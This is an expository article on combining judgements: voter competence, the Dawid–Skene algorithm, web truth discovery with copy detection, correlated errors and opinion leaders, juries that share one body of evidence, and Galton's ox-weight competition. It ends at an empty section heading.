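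The majority used to score a student should exclude that student's own vote. In a group of three voters at 0.7, each agrees with the majority 79% of the time if their own vote is part of it, which makes all three look better than they are. Unless M is known, the result gives only relative competence, but that is enough for choosing weights. Feld suggested using r − 0.5 as an approximate weight, because p − 0.5 is nearly proportional to the log-odds weight for competences between about 0.55 and 0.76. Above that range, the approximation gives the best voters too little weight. For the group with competences 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6, it gives a weight ratio of 4 to 1 instead of 5.4 to 1, but the decisions are the same.

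With three independent voters, one can also estimate each voter's absolute competence. Let s be 2p − 1, so a voter with competence 0.9 has s = 0.8 and a voter who guesses has s = 0. By the same algebra that gave Feld's formula, two voters' agreement rate r satisfies 2r − 1 = s₁ × s₂. If voters X and Y agree on 74% of questions, X and Z on 66%, and Y and Z on 62%, the three products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the two products that involve X and dividing by the third gives the square of X's s, which is 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64. X's s is therefore 0.8 and X's competence is 0.9. The same method gives competences of 0.8 for Y and 0.7 for Z.

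Two voters are not enough, because one agreement rate can't determine two competences. A 62% agreement rate fits voters who are right 80% and 70% of the time, but also voters who are right 90% and 65% of the time. *Measuring the reliability of clinical data* makes this case for medicine, where a definitive diagnosis may be too risky or expensive to obtain routinely, and illustrates it with three radiologists who independently evaluated the same patients. Torrance (1994) points out that treating a senior clinician as the answer key overestimates the juniors' error rates if the senior is sometimes wrong. If a senior and a junior are each right 90% of the time and err independently, they will agree only 82% of the time, so the junior will seem to be wrong almost twice as often as they really are.

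Courts present a harder problem, since each trial has new jurors and nobody can follow one juror across many cases. The 1983 review's theorem on real juries generalizes Poisson's solution. If all jurors have competence p and a share G of defendants is guilty, a juror votes to convict with probability

pG + (1 − p)(1 − G)

This one rate can't determine both unknowns. Poisson's values, p = 0.75 and G = 0.64, give 0.57, and so do p = 0.85 and G = 0.60. The share of seven-to-five convictions, which Poisson also used, distinguishes the two pairs, because it is 7% with his values and would be only about 1% with the other.

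Jurors who deliberate change their votes, so the modern version also needs a table that gives the probability of each final verdict for each possible first ballot. Once the table is fixed, conviction and acquittal rates determine p and G, which can be used to calculate the share of verdicts that are correct. In calculations with tables that fit real or mock juries, majority verdicts do better than unanimous ones on both kinds of error. But a general proof of this assumes that a minority in the right is no more likely to win over the majority than an equally large minority in the wrong. Anyone who thinks truth has an advantage in argument has reason to reject that assumption. All these methods also share the ambiguity that Poisson found, so they must assume that voters are on the whole better than chance.

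### The Dawid–Skene algorithm

The methods so far give each voter a single competence. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, dealt with medical records, where clinicians often choose among several categories and some mistakes are likelier than others. They estimated the clinicians' error rates and the patients' true categories together. An answer key would show who is reliable, and knowing who is reliable would give a good answer key. The algorithm starts from a rough key and improves each in turn:

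1. For each question, give every answer a provisional probability equal to the share of voters who chose it.
2. Score each voter against these probabilities, as if they were an answer key.
3. Use the scores as competences and recalculate the probability of each answer with Bayes' rule.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Dawid and Skene described this procedure, an example of what statisticians call expectation-maximization or EM, as "slow but sure".

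The invented table below has five voters and six yes-or-no questions. To keep the arithmetic short, each voter's competence is the same whether the true answer is yes or no, and the two answers are equally likely beforehand.

| Question | A | B | C | D | E | Share voting yes | Probability of yes after one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| 2 | no | no | no | yes | no | 0.20 | 0.13 |
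| 3 | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| 4 | no | no | no | no | yes | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| 5 | no | no | yes | no | no | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| 6 | yes | yes | no | no | no | 0.40 | 0.69 |

Voter A sided with 80% of the voters on the first five questions and with 40% on question 6, so A's provisional competence is (5 × 0.8 + 0.4)/6 = 0.73. B gave the same answers and gets the same score. D scores 0.67, and C and E score 0.57. Their log-odds weights are 1.01 for A and B, 0.69 for D, and 0.27 for C and E. On question 6, A and B's yes votes have a total weight of 2.02, and the no votes of C, D and E have 1.23, so one round of weighting overturns the three-to-two majority for no. The difference of 0.79 gives yes odds of e^0.79, or 2.2 to 1, and a probability of 0.69.

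In the second round, A and B score 0.88 and the probability of yes on question 6 rises to 0.95. Further rounds push A's and B's estimated competence towards 1. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, note that the algorithm often ends with probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, including in Dawid and Skene's own results, and that such certainty is usually implausible. To keep a short run of agreement from making any rater appear perfectly reliable, their software starts with a weak assumption about every rater, equivalent to roughly eight earlier ratings per category, 60% of them right.

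The full model gives each voter an error table with the probability of each possible answer for each possible truth. Pullin and colleagues refitted the model to ratings by five anaesthetists, who graded the health of 45 patients before surgery on a four-point scale. Most mistakes were off by one grade, and the combined ratings left real doubt about only five patients.

Five dentists' readings of a set of dental X-rays show why the error table can matter. All five called 1,880 teeth healthy, and only the fifth saw decay in another 789. In the model's estimate, the first four are very accurate on healthy teeth but worse at spotting decay, while the fifth is the reverse. The fifth dentist's reports of decay are then weak evidence, but their reports of healthy teeth are strong evidence, and a single competence score can't express the difference.

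Dawid–Skene can improve accuracy more than weighting votes by reliability does. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) reports simulations in which five expert and seven mediocre annotators labelled 1,500 items, with three annotators per item. Majority voting and reliability weighting each recovered 85.4% of the true labels, while Dawid–Skene recovered 88.7%. When annotators made different errors on the two classes, the figures were 79.4% for both voting methods and 88.1% for Dawid–Skene. Weighting did not improve accuracy because, among three voters who are all better than chance, weights change the outcome only if one voter outweighs the other two combined. The simulations made annotators' errors independent, so the results show what Dawid–Skene can do when its assumptions hold.

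With four categories, the error table contains twelve free numbers for each voter. According to *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014), the full model often overfits small datasets, meaning that it fits random variation as well as real patterns. Other versions also account for the difficulty of the question. In one called GLAD, which *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes, a voter with ability a is right on a question of easiness b with probability 1/(1 + e^(−ab)). A voter with ability 1 is right 88% of the time if b is 2, but only 55% of the time if b is 0.2.

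### How a bloc comes to look reliable

According to the review *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024), the key assumption of the Dawid–Skene model is that voters are independent once the true answer is fixed. In the table of six questions, A and B never disagreed. Two good independent voters would often produce that pattern, but so would one voter and a copy. If B copied A, B's answers add no information and should be dropped. Running one round on the remaining four voters gives "no" a probability of 0.66 on question 6, which reverses the answer reached with B included.

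The method for three voters fails in the same way. Suppose X and Y are copies with a competence of 0.7, and Z is independent with a competence of 0.8. X and Y always agree, and each agrees with Z 62% of the time. The formula then gives X and Y a competence of 1 and Z a competence of 0.62, so the best voter appears to be by far the worst.

All methods that infer reliability from agreement give too much weight to voters who make the same mistakes, because those voters agree more often than their accuracy justifies. In an iterative method, their answers then dominate the provisional answer key, which raises their scores again. More iterations make the error worse, and so do more questions, because the estimate settles more firmly on the wrong value. Dawid–Skene also gives poor results on panels of language models, as a later section describes.

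Shapley and Grofman propose a partial remedy for cases where it is already known which voters belong together. They divide the voters into blocs, find the best rule inside each bloc, and then treat each bloc as one voter with its own competence and log-odds weight. They expect this to be a very good approximation as long as the correlations between blocs are small. The problem is harder when nobody knows who copied whom.

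### Conflicting websites and copied errors

Computer scientists call the task of choosing among conflicting claims on many sites truth discovery. Websites often repeat each other without saying so. Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues, in *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, cite a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a false report of a second bankruptcy at United Airlines.

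*Truth Discovery with Multiple Conflicting Information Providers on the Web* (Yin, Han and Yu, 2008) introduced TruthFinder, an early method that estimates the trustworthiness of sites and the truth of their claims together, much as Dawid and Skene did with clinicians and patients. Unlike Dawid and Skene's method, it scores a claim by the probability that at least one of the sites making it is right, and leaves out the sites that contradict it. If three sites give one answer and three others give another, and each site has an accuracy of 0.7, both answers score 1 − 0.3³ = 0.973, although at most one can be true. A dampening factor reduces this overconfidence and roughly allows for copying between sites, but it is the same for every site.

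Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009), in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, tried to detect the copying itself. A question usually has one true answer and many false ones, so two independent sources will often give the same true answer but will seldom make the same mistake. Their settings for real data were a 20% error rate for each source, 100 possible false answers, and a copier that copies 80% of its values. With these settings, the probability that two independent sources give the same false answer is 0.2 × 0.2/100 = 0.0004. If one copies the other, it is 0.16. Each shared mistake therefore raises the odds of copying by a factor of 400. A shared true answer raises them by a factor of only 1.2, and a disagreement divides them by 5.

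On yes-or-no questions, a shared mistake is much weaker evidence of copying because there is only one way to be wrong. By the same formula, it raises the odds of copying by a factor of only 4.2. Two sources can also make the same mistake independently when one error is more likely than the others, such as giving an outdated address. Dong and colleagues extend their model to account for such uneven errors.

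A suspected copy still gets some weight, since a copier may check or add some values itself. Suppose three sources give the same answer, each pair has a 40% chance of being connected by copying, and a copier copies any given value with probability 0.8. The first source counts as one vote, the second as 1 − 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.68, and the third as 0.68² = 0.46, for a total of about 2.1 votes instead of 3. Finding shared mistakes requires knowing which answers are false, so the algorithm alternates between detecting copies and choosing answers. It also weights each source by the logarithm of nA/(1 − A), where A is the source's accuracy and n is the number of possible false answers. This is the log-odds weight adapted to many options.

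Their small example has five sources that list the employers of five researchers. Only the first source is right about everyone. The fourth and fifth copied from the third and added some errors of their own, and a plain vote gets three of the five researchers wrong. At first the algorithm also assigns a probability of 0.87 to copying between the first two sources, because they share three answers. Once it has provisionally chosen the true answers, that probability drops to 0.18, because all three shared answers are true. Detecting copying corrects two of the three errors, and weighting sources by accuracy corrects the last one in the fourth round.

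The test on real data used listings for 1,263 computer-science books from 877 online bookstores, which often disagreed about a book's authors. Dong and colleagues checked the results against the covers of 100 randomly chosen books.

| Method | Correct author lists |
|---|---|
| One vote per bookstore | 71% |
| Accuracy weights, ignoring copying | 79% |
| TruthFinder | 83% |
| Copy detection, equal weights | 83% |
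| Copy detection and accuracy weights | 87% |
| The same, with similar lists supporting each other | 89% |

With only 100 books, a gap of two or four points may be chance, but the gap between the plain vote and the best methods is too large to be chance. In a wider comparison, copy detection with accuracy weights gave a different answer from the plain vote on 143 books. It was right on 119 of them, and the plain vote was right on 15. Being widely copied was not a sign of quality, as a vote among only the ten bookstores that others probably copied most was right on 58% of the test books.

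Accuracy weights improved on the plain vote here even without copy detection. In artificial data where 80% of the sources were copiers, the weights did worse than the plain vote, because copied mistakes made the sources that shared them look accurate.

Dong and colleagues also measured how many colluding sources it takes to make the algorithm accept a false answer against 25 other sources. If the colluders copy one another completely, even 1,000 are not enough, because the algorithm detects the copying. If they copy only half the time and otherwise answer at random, six are enough. Four are enough if the source they copy is right about everything else and they copy it 80% of the time. Establishing five false answers this way takes more than 700.

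## What shared errors do to a majority

People can make the same mistakes without copying each other or even meeting. In *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) imagine a government that asks a group of economic advisers, at the end of 2007, whether a recession is coming. The government keeps them from talking to each other and adopts the majority's view. If the published accounts make the banks look healthier than they are, most advisers will rely on those accounts and wrongly predict growth. If they all learned the same faulty theory of credit markets, they will tend to misread the evidence in the same way. The weather can also link their votes by giving them all a headache on the same day.

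A common cause is an influence that acts on several voters at once. Suppose several advisers rely on the same published figures but otherwise err independently. The figures are sound 80% of the time. Each adviser is right with probability 0.8 when the figures are sound and 0.3 when they mislead, which gives an overall competence of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.7. Two fully independent advisers with that competence would both be wrong 9% of the time, but two of these advisers are both wrong 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.49 = 13% of the time. Learning that one adviser was wrong raises the probability that another was wrong from 30% to 43%, because it makes it more likely that the figures were misleading.

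The dependence disappears among cases where the figures mislead, and also among cases where they are sound, so that one adviser's mistake gives no information about another's. This follows a principle of the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. When events that don't influence each other coincide more often than chance would explain, they have a common cause, and they are independent once that cause is held fixed. Most models of dependent voting have this structure. Voters are independent under any given circumstances, but the circumstances vary from question to question.

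### The opinion leader

The simplest common cause is a person whom the others sometimes follow. The twelfth theorem in the 1983 review, "Think for Yourself, John", covers this case and comes from unpublished work by Guillermo Owen. One member of the group is the leader, and each other member adopts the leader's choice with probability f and otherwise votes independently. Everyone, including the leader, has the same competence p.

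Suppose everyone, including the leader, judges correctly with probability p = 0.6, and each other voter copies the leader with probability f = 0.2. If the leader is right, another voter can be right by copying (0.2) or by judging independently and correctly (0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48), for a total probability of 0.68. If the leader is wrong, a voter can be right only by judging independently, with probability 0.48. Each voter is still right 60% of the time overall. But in a very large group, the share of correct votes will be close to 68% when the leader is right and close to 48% when the leader is wrong. The majority will therefore almost always match the leader and be right about 60% of the time, whereas a large enough group without a leader would almost never be wrong.

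Grofman and colleagues wrote that the majority's accuracy is 0.6 for groups of every size, but this holds only for a single voter and in the limit. In a group of three that includes the leader, the majority is right if the leader and at least one other voter are right, or if the leader is wrong and both of the others are right. Its accuracy is therefore 0.6 × (1 − 0.32²) + 0.4 × 0.48² = 0.63. Accuracy rises further as the group grows, then falls back towards 0.6.

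| Voters | 1 | 3 | 41 | 1,001 | 10,001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.90 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 |
| Following a leader 20% of the time | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.60 |

The rise comes from the days when the leader is wrong. On those days the other voters are only slightly more likely to be wrong than right, so a group of 41 still reaches the right answer about a third of the time. The leader's mistake almost always decides the result only when the group has thousands of voters.

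Whether a large crowd can overcome its leader's mistakes depends on how often its members follow. When the leader is wrong, each follower is right with probability (1 − f)p, and the majority of a very large group is right only if this is above one half. That requires

f < 1 − 1/(2p)

In 1989 the statistician Philip Boland published a limit on how often voters can follow a leader without losing the benefit of numbers. The limit is 2% of the time for voters who are each right 51% of the time, 17% for those right 60% of the time, and 37.5% for those right 80% of the time. It never exceeds 50%, however competent the voters are.

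The condition doesn't depend on the leader's own competence. If the leader has a competence of 0.9, while the others have 0.6 and follow 20% of the time, a very large group is right 90% of the time. Following then makes a small group more accurate, but it still limits the accuracy of a large one. The leader need not be a person. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) mentions advertising and promotional campaigns, which also move many voters in the same direction.

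Boland's condition extends to questions with more than two options. Independent voters then don't have to be right more than half the time, only more likely to choose the correct option than any particular wrong one, because wrong votes are split among several options. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) restates a theorem that a large group remains reliable if f, the probability that a voter follows the leader, is below D/(1 + D), where D is the correct option's lead over its closest rival among voters who judge for themselves. If 40% of those voters would choose the correct option and 15% each of four wrong ones, D is 0.25 and voters can follow a leader less than 20% of the time. If a shared misconception instead draws 35% to one wrong option, D falls to 0.05 and the limit to about 5%.

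Majority voting is also a poor way to combine votes like these. In a huge group with p = 0.6 and f = 0.2, the winning side gets 68% of the votes if the leader is right and 52% if the leader is wrong. Someone who knew p and f could accept a large majority's answer, reject a narrow majority's, and almost always be right. In practice, nobody knows p and f well enough to overrule a 52% majority.

Owen's analysis also implies that a bloc of identical votes should count for less than the same number of independent votes. Suppose ten voters, one of them the leader, all choose the same option. The leader's vote multiplies the odds that the option is right by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. Any other member agrees with the leader with probability 0.68 if the leader is right and 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.52 if the leader is wrong, so each further vote multiplies the odds by only 0.68/0.52 = 1.31. Together, the ten votes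 raise the odds by a factor of about 17, as seven independent votes would. Ten independent votes would raise them by a factor of 58.

### The effective number of votes

The models so far describe where the dependence comes from. Often one knows only how strongly the votes go together, which the error correlation r measures. For two voters with the same competence,

r = (probability that both are right − p²) / [p(1 − p)]

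The two advisers are right at the same time in 53% of cases, so their error correlation r is (0.53 − 0.49)/0.21 = 0.19. Karge proves that if each voter follows a leader of the same competence with probability f, then r = f², because the leader links two votes only when both voters follow. Voters who follow a leader 20% of the time therefore have an error correlation of 0.04.

Even a small correlation puts a ceiling on the value of numbers. Take N voters with competence p, where every pair has correlation r, and look at the share of votes that are correct. Its average is p. Its variance, which measures how far it tends to stray from that average, is the sum of N variances of p(1 − p) and N(N − 1) covariances of r × p(1 − p), all divided by N². This simplifies to

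p(1 − p) × [1 + (N − 1)r] / N

For independent voters, r is 0 and the variance is p(1 − p)/N, which shrinks to nothing as the group grows. For correlated voters it never falls below p(1 − p)r. Setting the two expressions equal gives the effective number of votes, meaning the number of independent voters whose share of correct votes would vary as much:

N / [1 + (N − 1)r]

As N grows, this approaches 1/r.

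| Error correlation | 5 voters | 13 voters | 101 voters | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 4.3 | 8.8 | 20.2 | 25 |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.9 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 2.8 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |

Thirteen economic advisers whose errors have a correlation of 0.19 are equivalent to about four independent advisers, and a million of them would be equivalent to just over five. When the correlation is 0.5, going from 13 voters to 101 adds the equivalent of about a tenth of an independent vote.

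### Why one correlation is not enough

The effective number of votes describes how much the vote share varies, which is related to the majority's accuracy but doesn't determine it. In 1992 Krishna Ladha proved a guarantee that needs only the competences and the pairwise correlations. Arrhenius and Markström (2024), in *More, better or different?*, state it as follows: the majority is right with probability at least

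d² / (σ² + d²)

where d is N(p − 0.5), the expected number of correct votes beyond half, and σ² is the variance of the number of correct votes. For a very large group with equal correlations, this becomes (p − 0.5)² / [(p − 0.5)² + p(1 − p)r]. If p is 0.7 and r is 0.05, the majority is right at least 79% of the time.

With a little algebra, the guarantee for a very large group exceeds the competence of a single voter only if

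r < [1 − 1/(2p)]²

The right-hand side is the square of Boland's limit on following, and r in the leader model is the square of f, so the two conditions coincide. A group whose members follow their leader slightly more often than Boland's limit is right with probability p, and by Ladha's inequality no group with the same competence and correlation can do worse. The conditions allow only small correlations, up to 0.028 when p is 0.6, 0.08 when p is 0.7 and 0.14 when p is 0.8.

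A higher correlation removes the guarantee, though the majority may still do well. For the economic advisers, Ladha's formula guarantees only a 50% chance of a correct majority, but a very large group of them is right whenever the figures are sound, which is 80% of the time. A majority can also do well when jurors find guilt easier to recognize than innocence. If each juror is right 90% of the time about guilty defendants and 60% of the time about innocent ones, and both kinds are equally common, the jurors' votes have a correlation of 0.12. A large jury is still almost certain to be right, because the jurors are better than chance in both cases.

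Serguei Kaniovski showed that juries with the same correlations between pairs of voters can differ in accuracy, because dependence can also involve three or more voters at once. Juries with different correlations can also be equally accurate. One example he studied with Alexander Zaigraev is a jury that gets less accurate as it grows. Each juror is right 55% of the time, every pair has a correlation of 0.4, and there is no additional dependence among larger sets of jurors. Three such jurors reach a correct majority 54.5% of the time, and five do so 52.0% of the time, compared with 57.5% and 59.3% for independent jurors.

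Correlation can also be negative, which helps the majority. Suppose exactly two of three voters are right on every question, and each pair is equally likely to be right. Each voter has a competence of 2/3, but the majority is always right. A majority of three independent voters with that competence would be right 74% of the time. Arrhenius and Markström describe a larger version of this example, in which a bare majority is always right. The number of correct votes never varies, so σ² is zero and by Ladha's formula the majority is certain to be right.

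### The error that numbers cannot remove

A standard model from finance gives an exact limit for one common kind of dependence. Banks use it to estimate how many loans will default at once, with the state of the economy as the common cause. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, apply it to voters. Each voter gets a score on a question,

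score = √ρ × W + √(1 − ρ) × ε

where W is the same for everyone and ε is different for each voter. Both are random numbers from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One can think of W as how misleading the question is for everybody, and of ε as the individual voter's luck. The voter is right if the score is below Φ⁻¹(p), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal number is less than x and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. This cutoff makes each voter right with probability p.

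In a very large group, the voters' individual luck evens out and only W matters. For a given W, each voter is more likely right than wrong exactly when √ρ × W is below the cutoff. The majority is therefore wrong when W exceeds Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ, which has probability

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ)

For p = 0.8, Φ⁻¹(p) is 0.842. If ρ is 0.6, its square root is 0.775 and the ratio is 1.086, so an infinite group is wrong 13.9% of the time, compared with 20% for one voter. Numerical calculation shows that three such voters are wrong about 17% of the time, so adding the first two voters gives about half of the improvement possible from adding voters.

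| Competence | One voter's error | Infinite group, ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.4 | ρ = 0.6 | ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 30% | 12.0% | 20.4% | 24.9% | 27.9% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 3.0% | 9.2% | 13.9% | 17.3% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 0.2% | 2.1% | 4.9% | 7.6% |

The ρ in this formula is the correlation between the scores, which is larger than the error correlation r between the votes. For p = 0.8, a ρ of 0.6 corresponds to an r of about 0.37. Mistaking a value of ρ for a value of r would make the limit look much lower than it is. This matters for language models because Li and Hai measured the correlations between them on the scale of ρ.

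The model also shows that pairwise correlation alone is a poor guide to a majority's accuracy. Voters at 0.6 who follow a leader 20% of the time have r = 0.04. Under the normal model, a majority of voters with the same competence and the same r (which here means a ρ of 0.064) approaches 84% accuracy as the group grows. That is about what 25 independent voters would reach, in line with the effective number of votes. With the leader, the majority approaches only 60%, because each of the leader's mistakes shifts all the voters by the same amount, while W is usually small and only occasionally large.

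Li and Hai prove that if ρ is positive both when the right answer is yes and when it is no, every rule that uses only the votes has a risk of error that stays above a fixed minimum greater than zero, however many voters there are. In the leader example, a 52% majority showed that the leader was wrong, but here any share of votes can occur whichever answer is correct.

Shared errors also make a unanimous vote weaker evidence that the answer is right. Sasahara and colleagues simulated panels of fourteen advisers with a competence of 0.7. If the advisers are independent, all fourteen are wrong together on about one question in 20 million. With a correlation of ρ = 0.2 this happens on about one question in 2,000, and with ρ = 0.5 on about one in 67. The share of panels with at least two votes on each side fell from 95% with independent advisers to 82.5% at ρ = 0.2 and 63% at ρ = 0.5. Someone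 who judged panels by how often their members agree would therefore trust the most correlated panel most. Li and Hai add that if voters are more strongly correlated on bad proposals than on good ones, near-unanimous approval can be weaker evidence for a proposal than a smaller majority.

### Jurors who share one body of evidence

Dietrich and List (2002), in *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence*, consider a case in which the wind blows an innocent person's hair to a crime scene and every juror concludes that the person must have been there. According to the Condorcet jury theorem, a big enough jury would still reach the right verdict. That would be reasonable if each new juror brought independent evidence, but jurors usually review the same evidence, and the law generally forbids them to use anything they didn't hear in court.

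In Dietrich and List's model, the truth affects the jurors' votes only through the evidence. Each body of evidence has a best possible interpretation, the one an ideal observer would give without knowing the truth. A juror's competence is the probability of reaching that interpretation. Dietrich and List assume that this probability is above one half for any evidence and that, given the evidence, the jurors judge independently.

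Suppose the ideal interpretation of the evidence is correct in 90% of cases, and each juror finds it with probability 0.7. A single juror is right 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66% of the time, since a juror who misreads misleading evidence reaches the correct verdict. With 13 jurors, the majority finds the ideal interpretation 93.8% of the time and reaches the correct verdict 0.9 × 0.938 + 0.1 × 0.062 = 85% of the time. With 51 jurors, the majority is right 89.9% of the time, and adding more jurors never raises its accuracy above 90%.

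As a jury grows, its majority verdict approaches the ideal interpretation of the evidence, but adding jurors can't correct for evidence that is misleading or too thin. Dietrich and List contrast this with earlier work on dependence, in which moderately correlated juries still approach certainty, only more slowly than independent ones. With shared evidence, the limit is below certainty. A jury of 1,000 will split about 700 to 300 whether the evidence is sound or misleading, so the size of the majority reflects how easy the evidence is to interpret, not whether it points to the truth.

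This ceiling applies to most decisions, because the available information may not settle the question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions mathematics as an exception, since logic determines whether a conjecture is true. Even so, a large group of mathematicians can be wrong if something misleads or distracts them all.

The ceiling would disappear if the evidence grew with the group. If each doctor runs a separate test on a patient, every additional doctor adds information. But the Stanford entry points out that such tests can still share a cause of error. Something in the patient's body may spoil all of them, just as a liquid's acidity may spoil every test for a chemical in it. The assumption that evidence grows with the group is closest to true where people can run new experiments, which political questions rarely allow.

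### Independence or competence

Condorcet's theorem requires voters who are independent and better than chance, and Dietrich and Spiekermann argue that both conditions seldom hold for the same set of questions. Over a broad class, such as all criminal trials, jurors are plausibly right more often than not. But their votes are then correlated, because misleading evidence in some trials affects all the jurors. To make the votes independent, one has to hold the common causes fixed by considering only trials with the same evidence, witnesses and courtroom conditions. In some of these narrower classes, most jurors will be wrong.

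In a 2016 survey, also titled *Jury Theorems*, Dietrich and Spiekermann give the example of an innocent defendant who looks exactly like the murderer recorded on a security camera. Jurors who see that recording judge independently, but each is likely to convict, and adding more jurors makes a wrongful conviction almost certain.

Some philosophers reply that nobody stays worse than chance for long, because a voter who noticed could reverse every judgement. This is a good reason to expect people to be competent over a broad class of questions. It doesn't apply to the unlucky defendant's case, since a juror who could tell that the recording was misleading wouldn't be misled by it.

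The conflict explains why earlier theorems concluded that huge electorates are practically infallible, which almost nobody believes. According to Dietrich and Spiekermann, if 100,000 voters judged independently and each had a 0.51 probability of being right, the majority would be right with a probability of 0.99999999987. They regard this figure as evidence against the assumptions behind it.

### Larger groups are better but fallible

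Dietrich and Spiekermann's alternative, which the Stanford entry calls the competence-sensitive jury theorem, keeps the independence condition but weakens the competence condition. Voters must be independent given their common causes, but they may do worse than chance in some circumstances. For every amount x, circumstances in which their competence is 0.5 + x must be at least as likely as those in which it is 0.5 − x. For example, competence of 0.7 must be at least as common as competence of 0.3. Dietrich and Spiekermann call this a tendency to competence. Under these conditions, larger groups are more reliable, and as the group grows, the majority's accuracy approaches the probability that the circumstances favor the truth, plus half the probability that they are neutral.

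Larger groups do better because, in Condorcet's theorem, adding two voters to a group of N changes the majority's chance of being right by (2p − 1) × C(N, (N + 1)/2) × [p(1 − p)]^((N + 1)/2), where p is each voter's chance of being right. Replacing p by 1 − p changes only the sign of this expression, so two more voters raise the majority's chance of being right at p = 0.7 by exactly as much as they lower it at p = 0.3. If each value of p above 0.5 is at least as likely as the corresponding 1 − p, the expected gain is at least as large as the expected loss for every group size.

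The economic advisers don't meet this condition, because their competence is 0.8 when the figures are sound and 0.3 in the other 20% of cases, but never 0.7. As the group grows, the gains at 0.8 shrink faster than the losses at 0.3, because 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 is smaller than 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 and the formula raises these products to a power. The majority's accuracy peaks at 80.7% with thirteen advisers and then declines towards 80%. The accuracy of the group with an opinion leader rises and falls for the same reason, since its members' competence is sometimes 0.48 and never 0.52.

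A drop from 80.7% to 80% hardly matters, but the drop from 73% to 60% in the leader example does. So the theorem depends on an assumption that is hard to check, because it covers all the circumstances voters might face. Dietrich and Spiekermann reply that one need not know the exact probabilities, only that some are larger than others. This condition is weaker than the classical theorem's, but the leader example shows that it can fail even when voters are on average clearly better than chance.

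### More voters or more sources

When the members of a group share a source of error, adding a different source of information can improve the majority's judgement more than adding people. Suppose 3,000 advisers all rely on the same figures, which are sound 80% of the time. Their majority is right 80% of the time. Now suppose the advisers are split evenly among three sets of figures, each of which is misleading 20% of the time, independently of the others. About 63% of the advisers are right if two sets are sound, and about 47% if only one is. The majority is therefore right whenever at least two sets are sound, which happens 89.6% of the time. This almost halves the majority's error rate, from 20% to 10.4%, without making any adviser more competent.

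The Stanford entry distinguishes diversity from unequal competence. People with different sources, methods or training can be right equally often, but for different reasons. When a group is diverse in this sense, its members' mistakes are only weakly correlated.

Discussion before a vote gives voters the same information, which makes their mistakes more alike, so critics since Rawls have worried that it undermines Condorcet's theorem. But it also gives each voter more information to judge with. Five independent jurors with a competence of 0.6 reach a correct majority 68.3% of the time. If they talk until they all hold the same opinion, the vote adds nothing, and discussion improves on independent voting only if that shared opinion is right more than 68.3% of the time.

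The Stanford entry takes the optimistic view that discussion usually makes people more competent, though groups sometimes spread misleading evidence or follow a bad leader. According to the entry, competence can also depend on group size. In a very large group, discussion may become less useful, and members may feel less responsible and make less effort. The best size may then be finite, but it can be larger than the size at which each member is most competent, because more votes can outweigh a small loss of individual competence.

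## Averaging numerical estimates, and what diversity adds

The theorems so far concern votes. When the answer is a number, a group can average its members' estimates instead, and errors on opposite sides of the truth partly cancel.

### Galton's ox

Galton (1907), in *Vox Populi*, analysed a competition at a livestock show in Plymouth. Visitors paid sixpence to guess how much a fat ox would weigh once slaughtered and dressed, and the best guesses won prizes. Galton discarded 13 defective or illegible entry cards and ranked the other 787. The middle guess was 1,207 pounds, 9 pounds (0.8%) above the 1,198 he gave as the dressed weight.

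Those figures are slightly wrong. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, went through Galton's papers and found that the middle guess was 1,208 and the ox weighed 1,197, an error of 11 pounds. Galton had miscopied the weight, and then seems to have changed the wrong number when he tried to correct his arithmetic. Two weeks after Galton's article appeared, a reader named Hooker asked about the mean, which he estimated at 1,196 from Galton's table. Galton replied that it was 1,197, which matches the ox's weight to the pound.

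Galton preferred the median because it fits the idea of one vote per person. A majority of the entrants would think any other figure too high or too low. The median is also less affected by mistakes. If one entrant had written 12,000 instead of 1,200, the mean would have risen by almost 14 pounds and the median by very little. The mean did better here because the low guesses were further from the median than the high ones. A quarter of the entrants guessed 1,162 or less, 46 pounds below the median, while the top quarter began only 28 pounds above it.

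One entrant guessed 1,197 exactly, and by Galton's table roughly one in ten came closer than the median. Some retellings, including *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* (2015), wrongly say that the crowd beat all its members.

Hitting the exact pound was partly luck. The guesses had a standard deviation of 62 pounds, so the mean of 787 independent guesses would typically stray about 2 pounds from whatever value the guesses centred on. The crowd's size explains why the mean was stable, but not why the guesses centred on the right weight. Perry-Coste (1907), in *Not a Vox Populi, but a Vox Expertorum*, objected that Galton had recorded the judgement of experts, not of the public. Galton answered that 800 entrants were too many to be mostly experts, that some guesses were wildly off, and that people who know little about horses still bet on races. He admitted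 he had no facts to test this, and suggested that future entry cards should ask for the entrant's occupation.

### The diversity prediction theorem

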